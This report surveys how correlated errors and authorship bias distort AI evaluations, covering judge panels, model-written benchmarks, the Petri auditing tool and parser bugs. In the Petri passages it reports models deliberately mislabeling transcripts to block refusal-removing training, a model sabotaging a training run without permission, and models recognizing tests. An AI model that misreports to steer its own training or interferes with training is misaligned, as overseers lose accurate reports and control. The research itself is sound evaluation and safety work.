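Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree about 65% of the time if they were independent. If they agree 80% of the time, their similarity is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

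They also asked nine models to judge written answers from 39 others without seeing a reference answer. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored higher, with 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

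### Whether stronger models fail more alike

These results seem to conflict with those of Nogueira and colleagues, who found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Part of the difference comes from the choice of models. Goel and colleagues matched each model with others of similar accuracy, whereas most of the twelve models in the contest study were much weaker than the best ones. The pair with the least overlap was GPT-OSS, with 80% of its retained programs fully correct, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 45%. Pairs of strong models achieved only a moderate share of the gain expected if their failures were independent, so the contest results don't show that strong models are especially different from one another.

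Weak models also share some simple mistakes. On one contest problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow, and the strongest models wrote none. A model that stops making such mistakes will share fewer mistakes with weak models, even if its remaining ones resemble those of other strong models.

The studies also count different events. Nogueira and colleagues recorded a shared failure whenever two programs failed the same test, even if their outputs differed. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer on questions they both got wrong. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer in 40% of those cases, or 4% of all questions. Two stronger models might both be wrong on only 5% of questions but give the same wrong answer in 70% of those cases, or 3.5% of all questions. The stronger pair would produce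 slightly fewer false passes, but a larger share of their joint errors would go undetected.

Errors in the answer keys may also account for some of the trend. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to have made the same mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors, since it makes fewer real ones. Neither Kim nor Goel and colleagues measured how much this contributes.

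The disagreement concerns models from different developers. For repeated attempts by a single model, the contest results clearly show that even the strongest models kept failing on the same inputs. This is only indirect evidence about successors, because a successor is a different model from the one that wrote its evaluation code. But it suggests that greater capability alone doesn't make a model's mistakes random.

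### Judges and overseers from different families

If models from different families made largely separate mistakes, an evaluator could use a second family as a check. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether they do, using 15 open models from five families. They had pairs of models judge the same true or false claims and counted how often both accepted a false one, which they call false agreement. Its rate follows the formula for two checkers given earlier, extended to checkers with different error rates.

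Gorbett and colleagues compared model families using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 for pairs within a family to 0.26 for pairs across families. False agreement fell much less, from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With the other type, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of all false agreement came from the models' individual error rates, which changing families doesn't reduce. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is far more informative than knowing which families its models belong to.

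The studies that report correlations between errors mostly find the same moderate difference. They include *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), which covers 67 models and reports family correlations for 15 of them, and *SynthAVE* (2026), in which 21 combinations of models and prompts judged labels for online shopping.

| Study | Task | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
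|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Mixed question sets | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *SynthAVE* | Judging product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false claims, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false claims, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The correlations across families are high enough to remove most of the benefit of a large panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

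effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On another set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points.

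Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed, and found that difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main set, or 14% with a finer grouping. However, annotator disagreement measures difficulty for people, and an item could be easy for people but hard for every model.

A panel can still be more accurate than any one of its judges, as it was in *SynthAVE*, where 21 judges amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes. Whether a panel beats its best judge seems to depend on whether that judge is clearly better than the rest, as in Kohli's second set, where the best judge's vote counted no more than the others.

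An average correlation also understates how often a whole group fails. Chen found that all 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%. With so few problems, the plausible range for the observed rate is 3% to 8%. On programming tasks, which Chen graded by running the code, the whole group failed on 7.9%. These rates limit how accurate voting can be, because a vote can't produce the right answer when every model is wrong.

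Chen's study also shows how a harness can distort this kind of measurement. An early version of the harness's parser misread the answers of models that wrote at length. After Chen corrected it, accuracy changed by 5 points for the average model and by 26 points for Llama 4 Maverick. An uncorrected bug like this could make wordy models appear to fail together on questions they had answered correctly.

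*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about real events. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same surprises, and Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among them.

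### Distance from evaluation code

The models in these studies vary widely in age and ability.

| Study | Models | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Ron and colleagues | 23, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Writing one program |
| Nogueira and colleagues | 12, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-v3.2 | Solving contest problems |
| Kim and colleagues | More than 350, from 2024 or earlier | Multiple-choice questions, rating résumés |
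| Goel and colleagues | 130 open models, mostly from 2024 | Multiple-choice questions |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 open models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families | Judging true or false claims |
| Kohli | 9, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o | Judging pairs of sentences |
| Chen | 67, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mathematics, science and programming |

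The finding that more capable models make more similar errors comes from the oldest models in the table. Chen tested the newest models, from the first half of 2026. Their errors still correlate strongly, but Chen didn't test whether the correlation rises with ability. Ron and colleagues also used models from 2026, but only on one program. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models of their time, partly because of cost.

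None of these experiments tested harness code. The missile program is probably the closest equivalent, since it applies fixed rules to data and returns a verdict, as a grader does. But in that experiment and in the contest study, all the models wrote programs for the same task. In an evaluation, the author model writes a parser or grader while the subject model does a different task, and a wrong answer passes only if their mistakes are compatible. That should happen less often than two programs failing on the same input.

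Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because they are short, precise, and have one correct behavior. If programs fail together even there, they should do so more often in ordinary software, where requirements are vague. Requirements for evaluation code are often vague too. For example, "extract the final answer" leaves unclear what to do with two answers. But much evaluation code is far simpler than finding the smallest circle around three points, so a capable model may make few mistakes of any kind in it. Nobody has yet run such an experiment on parsers and graders, so it is unknown whether the vagueness or the simplicity matters more.

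## Benchmarks written by a model and the advantage of their author

Kim and colleagues found that when one model's answers serve as the answer key, models that share its mistakes score too high. A model that writes a whole benchmark also chooses the topics and wording, and those choices may favor it too. The extra score a model gets on a benchmark it wrote is its generator advantage, also called self-bias.

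### From a topic list to a finished test

A developer starts by giving the author model a description of the task. In BenchMaker, the main method that Yuan, Li and colleagues studied in *SILENCER* (2025), the model first lists attributes of possible questions, such as topic, and several values for each attribute. A program picks a random combination of values, and the model writes a question to fit it, along with a reference answer. The model then goes over its answers step by step and corrects any that seem wrong.

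The author model's habits can affect every step. A model with the wrong leap-year rule from the calendar example probably won't list century years as a topic. If a question still spans February 1900, the model will confirm its wrong reference answer when it checks its work. The questions may also be easier for the author model to interpret than for other models, because they are in its own style.

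Even simple filters can change what a benchmark covers. In *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026), GPT-4o mini wrote short scenarios in which someone broke a guideline for good practice, such as a teacher who took weeks to return grades. A program then removed duplicates, scenarios of the wrong length, and those with unrealistic content or wording that gave the answer away. For six of the 42 teaching guidelines, no scenario passed, so the benchmark doesn't test them. If a different model had written the scenarios, the benchmark might have left out different guidelines.

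Some systems also have models write the harness. In *A2Eval* (2026), which evaluates models meant to control robots, one agent writes the code that runs the subject model and another writes the code that scores it. The scoring agent receives the subject model's outputs before writing its code, so the code may suit that model's way of answering better than another's.

### Separating the advantage from ability

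A good model should do well on any test, so a high score on its own benchmark doesn't prove that it had an advantage. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this in two steps. They first divided each model's score by the average score of a set of reference models, which adjusts for how hard the benchmark is. They then compared the result with the same model's result on a benchmark written by people:

self-bias = relative score on its own benchmark − relative score on a human-written benchmark

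Suppose a model scores 66% on its own benchmark, where the reference models average 60%, and 70% on a human-written one, where the reference models also average 70%. Dividing the model's score by the reference average gives relative scores of 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is the difference, 0.10. That is a tenth of the reference average on the model's own benchmark, which is 6 percentage points, not 10.

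The experiment used seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each model wrote benchmarks and was tested on the benchmarks written by all the others. The human-written benchmarks used for comparison were MATH for mathematics and MMLU-Pro for language understanding. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

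DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B did worse than expected on model-written benchmarks in both mathematics and language understanding. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination. Questions from the human-written benchmarks had probably leaked into the model's training data, which inflated its scores on those benchmarks and made its normal performance on the model-written ones look like a decline. A statistical test showed signs of contamination in two of the seven models for mathematics and in four for language understanding.

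Contamination makes the figures for individual models unreliable, but it should have little effect on the averages. The seven models also served as the reference models, so their relative scores average 1 on any benchmark. If contamination raises one model's relative score, it lowers the others' by the same total, so the errors cancel when the seven self-biases are averaged. The resulting average is close to the interaction in the author-by-subject table described earlier.

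### Wrong answers matter more than style

Yuan and colleagues then tested three possible causes separately, by letting the model control only one part of the benchmark at a time.

| What the model supplied | Self-bias in mathematics | Self-bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of human-written questions | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
| The choice of questions, with wording and answers from elsewhere | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
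| The reference answers to human-written questions | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |

The three figures in each column add up to more than the total self-bias, so the causes must overlap. Reference answers matter most, accounting for 67% of the sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

In the test of question choice, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced human annotators because of the cost. Two of the seven author models also came from OpenAI, and any mistake they shared with o3-mini would have counted as a right answer. The test of reference answers doesn't have this problem because people had already written its questions and correct answers.

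The paper includes a short proof of why reference answers have this effect. A model's answers vary between runs, so suppose it gives answer y with probability p(y). The chance that it matches its own reference answer is then the sum of p(y)² over all possible answers. The chance that a different model, with probabilities q(y), matches that reference answer is the sum of p(y)·q(y). Averaged over a group of models, a model's chance of matching its own reference answer is at least as high as its chance of matching one drawn from the whole group, with equality only if all the models have the same probabilities.

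Suppose the author model answers the calendar question with 2,922 in 80% of runs and with the correct 2,921 in the rest. If one run supplies the reference answer, another run of the same model matches it 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A better model that answers 2,921 in 80% of runs and 2,922 in the rest matches the reference only 32% of the time.

### What the corrections removed

SILENCER is also a set of corrections, one for each cause. Each author model merges its list of topics with the other authors' lists. A randomly chosen author rewords each question. The original author then sees the other models' answers and reasoning, and may revise its reference answer. Finally, a program pools questions from all the authors into one benchmark.

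Yuan and colleagues tested the corrections with random groups of authors, a larger set of reference models, and a third subject, commonsense reasoning, so the starting values differ slightly from the earlier averages.

| Corrections | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Merged topics only | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Rewording only | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
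| Revised answers only | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, pooled with weights | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The three corrections together removed only 17% of the self-bias in mathematics, 36% in language understanding and 15% in commonsense reasoning. Wrong answers were the main cause of the bias, but revising the answers helped less than one might expect. In mathematics, revision raised the share of correct reference answers only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini, so most of the wrong ones stayed in the benchmark. The author model also made the final decision on the answers, and it may have kept those it was confident about.

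Pooling questions from several models removed most of the remaining self-bias. Each model writes only part of a pooled benchmark, and the other parts favor the models that wrote them. When every model wrote an equal share, the self-bias in mathematics fell from 0.031 with three authors to 0.008 with seven. The full method also made the benchmarks more accurate overall, raising the average correlation between models' scores on the generated benchmarks and on human-written ones from 0.655 to 0.833. It used about 30% more tokens.

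The program compares the scores from each author's questions with the scores from the whole pool, gives less weight to authors whose results differ, and repeats this until the weights settle. This works if the authors make different mistakes. If most of them share a mistake, it affects the pooled scores too, and the program could give less weight to an author that avoids it. Several authors from one model family would therefore be a poor choice, though Yuan and colleagues don't report results for such a group.

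### When the author also does the scoring

Mathematics questions have a single right answer, but the quality of a translation or an essay has to be judged, often by the model that wrote the task. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement at Google in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages that AI models handle less well: Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote each text scored its translations from 1 to 6.

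Xu and colleagues turned the scores into a ranking for each text. Each model gave its own translations the best average rank across the four languages.

| Translations by | Rank from Gemini | Rank from GPT | Rank from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Self-bias here is the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank it gets from the other two models. A model that is good at translation ranks well with all three, so the subtraction removes the effect of ability. Claude's self-bias, for example, is 1.12 minus 1.67, or −0.55, and a negative value means the model favors itself. The measure is relative, because the other two models have their own biases and no human judged these translations.

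Xu and colleagues separated the two sources of bias by replacing one at a time. They scored the translations with an independent translation metric, which left only the effect of the model-written texts. They also had the models score translations of human-written texts, which left only the effect of the models' scoring.

| Texts | Scoring | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the model | Independent metric | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
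| By people | By the model | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| By the model | By the model | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing the texts and from scoring compound, because all three models favored themselves more when they did both than when they only wrote the texts. The evidence that writing adds to the bias from scoring is weaker. Claude showed a larger bias when it scored texts it had written than when it scored human-written texts, but Gemini and GPT showed a smaller one. This comparison is rough because the texts differed, but it suggests that scoring contributed more to the bias than writing did.

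Models gained part of their advantage as authors by avoiding difficult texts. When a model had to supply a reference translation with each text, it wrote texts that were easier for it to translate. But the bias persisted when the models wrote only the texts, which Xu and colleagues attribute to repetitive writing. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT's got stuck repeating a phrase. One Aymara text about cell phones repeated a single word dozens of times, yet Gemini translated it into a normal English sentence. Gemini was somewhat better than the other models at repairing its own faulty texts in this way. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because none of Claude's texts had this fault and Claude had the largest overall bias.

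Xu and colleagues made the set of texts more varied by picking, from each model's 200 texts, the 50 least like the rest. Compared with a random 50, this reduced the bias from the texts by just under a fifth for Gemini and GPT, and eliminated Claude's, which was already small. When the models also did the scoring, picking varied texts had no significant effect for GPT.

The bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English, at most 0.15 in either direction for translations into Bemba and Aymara. Each model also wrote prompts for open-ended chat and judged all the replies. In English and Korean, the self-bias was near zero for Gemini and Claude but about −0.21 for GPT-4.1, almost the same as GPT-4.1's self-bias in Bemba. Xu and colleagues describe the self-bias in English and Korean as near zero, which does not fit the GPT-4.1 result. A lack of fluency may therefore explain much of Gemini's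 bias but not GPT's.

Most coding and safety benchmarks are in English, so the translation results probably overstate the advantage on them. The advantage also matters less when the models differ greatly in ability. All three author models ranked three weaker open models in the same order.

### Safety scenarios

Some safety tests also depend on a model's writing. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests how a model behaves in simulated situations. A person writes a short instruction about the behavior to look for. An auditor model then creates the situation as it goes along by playing the user, setting the system message, and inventing tools and their results. The target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. In this report's terms, the auditor is an author model and the target is the subject model.

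Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Users can assign the auditor, target and judge roles to different models, as Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* shows, but some use one model as both auditor and judge. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the scenarios and judged the results. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), GPT-5.5 did both, with versions of GPT-4.1 as the targets. The auditor and targets were from the same family, but this probably did little harm because the study compared versions of a single model, and any advantage would have been similar for all of them.

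Comparisons between companies don't have this protection. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed more aligned behavior than other developers' models. If Claude models have an advantage in scenarios that a Claude model writes, that advantage could contribute to a ranking like this.

It is unclear whether a model's authorship of a benchmark affects the results, or whether any effect would favor the model's own family. A Claude auditor might write situations that Claude models handle well. A Claude target might also recognize a Claude-written scenario as a test and behave more carefully. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that outputs from recent Claude models mention being tested much more often than those from Gemini 3 Pro, and that more realistic scenarios reduced these mentions by a median of 47.3% across Claude models. It is not known whether Claude models recognize Claude-written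 scenarios more easily than scenarios from other sources.

Searching for scenarios can have the opposite effect. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for serious failures and revised their scenarios until they found some. They developed one scenario, about sabotaging a training run, mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 2. Lynch and colleagues warn that a low rate may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would make that model fail. They call for fixed, shared scenarios that don't favor any model family.

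Petri 2.0 comes closest to the comparison that would show whether models have an advantage on scenarios written by their own family. Anthropic used both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as auditors to write the scenarios. Each auditor ran 181 instructions on every target, and judges from three companies scored the transcripts, which gave 1,086 scores per target. But Anthropic published only averages over both auditors. There seems to be no published comparison with a separate result for each pairing of auditor family and target family, although these transcripts would be enough to make one.

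Averaging over two auditors doesn't remove any advantage they give their own model families. If each auditor lowered its own family's misbehavior scores by 0.02, the average scores of Claude and GPT models would fall by 0.01, while those of Gemini and Grok models wouldn't change. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 got the best results overall. They may be the safest models, but the averages don't rule out that the choice of auditors helped them. According to *Petri*, an online summary of the tool, Anthropic later tested Claude Mythos Preview in the same way, averaging over results from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as auditors.

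One experiment by Lynch and colleagues found that results differed by auditor family, though it concerned the auditor's verdict and not the scenario. They asked auditors to label whether a target had obeyed its operator, and told them that a label of "non-compliant" would lead to training that removed the target's refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all 10 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 of 10, while GPT-5.4 made no such errors. When the stated consequence was reversed, none of the three gave a wrong label. The Claude auditors apparently mislabeled targets to protect behavior they approved of, rather than by honest mistake.

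Using real material leaves less for the auditor to invent. When Anthropic supplied the auditor with real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the scenarios passed as real in 32.8% of comparisons instead of 4.6%, and the rate at which target models cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about invented environments, but the average could stay the same while scores rose for one model family and fell for another. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from publicly available records of real coding sessions. The auditor takes over partway through, so its writing affects only the later part of the test.

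### Whether a successor inherits the advantage

Neither study of generator advantage tested successors. Xu and colleagues used one model from each of three companies. Yuan and colleagues included some related models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and tested every model on every other model's benchmark. They didn't analyze whether related models have an advantage on each other's benchmarks, though their data could show this.

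There is reason to expect a successor to inherit part of the advantage, because most of it came from wrong reference answers, and a model's relatives can benefit from those too, as in the answer-key experiment by Kim and colleagues. The matching formula suggests how the advantage would shrink as models diverge. In the calendar example, the author model matched its own reference answer 68% of the time, and the better model matched it 32% of the time. A successor that has partly unlearned the mistake and gives each answer half the time would match it 50% of the time.

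Biased judgment can also persist across versions. In a separate experiment, Lynch and colleagues gave judge models fixed transcripts and the same warning about training. Five Claude models, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other developers. All the transcripts showed a Claude model refusing on ethical grounds that Claude models tend to care about, so the other developers' models might do worse on different material.

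When a successor inherits only part of the author model's advantage, the benchmark can understate its improvement over the author model and overstate its performance against a rival. Suppose 12 of 100 reference answers are wrong, about the rate in the mathematics benchmarks of Yuan and colleagues. The author model repeats all 12 mistakes, while its successor repeats six and answers the other six correctly. A rival also gets six of the 12 right, but its six wrong answers don't match the reference answers. All three models answer 70 of the remaining 88 questions correctly. The benchmark therefore scores the author model at 82, the successor at 76 and the rival at 70, although they actually answer 70, 76 and 76 questions correctly.

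| Model | Questions truly answered correctly | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Author model | 70 | 82 |
| Successor | 76 | 76 |
| Rival | 76 | 70 |

The successor appears to be 6 points better than a rival of equal ability. It also appears to be 6 points worse than the model it improved on, because it loses points for each mistake it has stopped making. A developer might then reject the successor, believing it to be worse than the earlier model.

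In safety tests, developers also compare new models with their predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports slightly more misaligned behavior in these models than in Claude Opus 5, but less than in Claude Mythos 5. An advantage that all these models shared equally would not affect this comparison. But if one model resembled the auditor more closely than the others, that resemblance could produce a small difference between versions even without a change in safety.

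## Answer parsing, defaults and untested edge cases

Even with good questions and correct reference answers, a harness can score a model wrongly because it parses the model's output incorrectly. Instructions for a harness rarely specify how to parse an answer or what to record when there isn't one, so whoever writes the code decides. A model that writes the code is likely to make choices that suit its own way of answering.

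### Rules for reading an answer

Small differences between parsers can greatly change a score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems once, then scored the same saved responses with three parsers. The first took the last number in each response and gave 90.4%. The second took the number after a marker of four hash signs and gave 87.9%. The third looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign and gave only 54.6%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the calculation.

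A parser also needs rules for thousands separators, fractions, decimals and units. If the reference answer is 0.75, a model may write 3/4, .75 or 75%. Code that compares characters rejects all three. Code that converts text to numbers can accept the first two, but it needs a rule for the percent sign, since dropping the sign leaves 75.

Parsers can fail when a response contains more than one answer. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that the parser failed on 1.3% of 500 manually checked responses, and almost half of those failures came from responses with several contradictory answers. A parser can also follow a different rule from the one in the prompt. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. In one, the prompt requires a coded severity rating on the last line, but the parser takes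 the last rating anywhere in the response. The two rules disagreed on 30.4% of the responses in which at least one found a rating.

In coding tasks, a working solution can fail the tests because its function has the wrong name. The tests in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, call a function by name, but the prompts used in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) didn't state the name. When Fetanat added it, the share of problems that Qwen-2.5-7B solved in at least one of 128 attempts rose from 12.5% to 79.4%.

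A developer can parse answers with a language model instead of fixed patterns, but the parser may change an answer while reading it. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes logs from a task in which models had to join letters together. The models often put hyphens or spaces between the letters, and the parser sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one by removing them.

### Missing answers, timeouts and crashes

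A harness also has to record something when it finds no answer. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts such responses as wrong, partly because following instructions is a skill in itself. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* excludes them. Both choices are defensible, but they can produce very different scores. On a test about the causes of software vulnerabilities, the original parser could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses, and both were correct. Berriche and colleagues point out that Gemma-4 scores 100% if the harness excludes the unreadable responses and 0.2% if it counts them as wrong. Gemma-4 scored 70.9% with their standardized harness, which used a language model to read the answers.

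Missing answers often result from a limit on output length. With a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on the mathematics problems in Verma's experiments, because the harness cut off 59.2% of its responses. With 1,024 tokens it scored 93.2%. When Verma turned on the model's reasoning mode, it used all 256 tokens for reasoning and scored 8.4%. An author model that answers briefly might therefore choose a limit that cuts off a wordier model's answers.

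A token limit can also stop a model from answering. One harness in the cybersecurity audit set a limit of five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected every request. The harness then treated the error messages as answers and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%, because letters in some messages happened to match the correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

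Other failures come from the test environment rather than the model's output. Anthropic found that a brief rise in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded, and that success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, rose when agents had more computing resources to spare. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), all ten runs on one task scored zero because the environment lacked a software package.

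Most of these errors are false fails, but a careless default can also create false passes. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) describes a 3,700-line harness with one part in Python and another in Go. A default value in one part hid the result calculated by the other, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success. Tests of individual functions and of the whole system missed the error, which Gilda and Gilda found by examining the database.

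A safer default is to treat anything unexpected as a failure. In Fetanat's follow-up study, *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a program passes only if the harness receives an explicit success signal after the tests finish, so a program that exits normally without the signal fails. This rule stops programs from passing when their tests never ran, but a fault in the harness can make a correct program fail.

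### A parser that suits its author

Suppose an author model writes the following parser and grader for questions like the calendar question, whose right answer is 2,921 days.

```python
import re

def parse(output):
    match = re.search(r"Answer: (\d+)", output)
    return int(match.group(1)) if match else None

def grade(output, reference):
    return parse(output) == reference
```

The parser looks for the word "Answer", a colon, a space and a run of digits. If it finds nothing, it returns `None`, Python's value for "no result". The author model then tests it on three examples of its own:

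```python
assert parse("Answer: 2921") == 2921
assert parse("8 * 365 + 1 = 2921\nAnswer: 2921") == 2921
assert parse("I am not sure.") is None
```

All three tests pass, but the parser misreads several other ways of writing the same answer.

| Model's output | Parser returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `Answer: 2921` | 2921 | Pass |
| `Answer: 2921 days` | 2921 | Pass |
| `Answer: 2,921` | 2 | False fail |
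| `**Answer:** 2921` | None | False fail |
| `\boxed{2921}` | None | False fail |
| `Answer: 2922. No, 1900 had no leap day. Answer: 2921` | 2922 | False fail |

Suppose a successor and a rival each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The successor formats its answers the way the author model does, but the rival puts a comma in ten of its correct answers. The parser marks those ten wrong, so the successor scores 60 and the rival 50. In the earlier formula, the false-fail rate b is zero for the successor and about 17% for the rival.

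*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides a real counterpart to the last row of the table. Gringras tested six models on safety benchmarks. One, Llama 4, tended to reason at length before giving its final answer. Gringras's parser took the last answer in each response instead of the first, which raised Llama 4's accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 76.7% to 93.0%. The choice made little difference to the other five models, so a developer who looked only at those models' outputs could easily have kept the worse rule.

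The same parser can also give the author's family a false pass. Suppose the author model answers the questions itself to produce the reference answers, and the harness reads them with `parse`. On three of the 100 questions, the author model writes "That depends on the calendar", so the parser returns `None` and the harness stores that as the reference answer. A successor with the same habit also gets `None`, and it passes because Python treats `None` as equal to `None`. A rival that gives the right number fails. If each model actually answers 60 questions correctly and the rival's 60 include these three, the successor scores 63 and the rival 57.

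The author's third test doesn't prevent this, since the parser should return `None` when there is no answer. The mistake is in `grade`, which never checks whether a reference answer exists.

Gringras reports a small error that may have a similar cause. In one experiment, the parser found no valid answer in ten of 2,200 multiple-choice responses, but the harness recorded five of them as safe. All five came from a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The grader may have checked only that the answer differed from the sycophantic one, so a missing answer would pass.

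### Why the author's tests miss a rival's format

A test can reveal a parsing error only if its input triggers the error. Let q be the share of the author's invented examples that use a certain format. If the author writes n examples independently, the chance that at least one uses the format is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose the author model puts a comma in one of every 200 numbers it makes up as test examples. Ten examples would include a comma only 4.9% of the time, and a hundred examples only 39%. If another model uses commas in half its numbers, ten of its real outputs would include one 99.9% of the time. If the author model never produces a format, none of its examples will include it, however many it writes. Real outputs from other models are therefore much more useful than a longer list of invented ones. Programs written by the same model also tend to fail together more on edge cases,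 as the contest experiments showed, so asking it for a second parser is a weak check.

Correct examples can be misleading for the same reason. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* compared its scoring code with a benchmark's official version on the reference programs for 30 tasks, and the two agreed on all of them. The study still had to rescore 42 runs and 294 saved program versions because of defects in the scoring procedure. Finished reference programs probably hang, crash or produce odd output less often than an agent's unfinished work.

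Code can also work as intended but rest on a wrong assumption about the data. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of bugs reported in evaluation harnesses, describes a version of the BBQ test that was written on the assumption that the "unknown" answers were always at certain positions in a list. The dataset had a different layout, so the harness misclassified more than 8,000 items. In the study, 43.3% of the reported issues involving algorithmic errors arose in the scoring of individual answers.

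### Bugs in code that AI wrote or may have written

Few reports of harness bugs say whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code. The clearest case of AI authorship is in *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a research agent that writes its own tasks and scoring code. One task was to find as many strings of zeros and ones as possible, with no two too similar. The agent gave 215 strings as the best known result. It tested its scoring code on four valid and six invalid examples, and the code handled all ten correctly.

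A separate audit then checked a public leaderboard and found a set of 223 strings, and the agent's code accepted the set as valid. The audit also tried 18 ways to trick the code, and none worked. The code was sound, but the reference value was out of date, and the agent's examples couldn't have revealed this. The audit rejected the task within 15 minutes of the agent starting to write it, so the mistake probably affected no scores.

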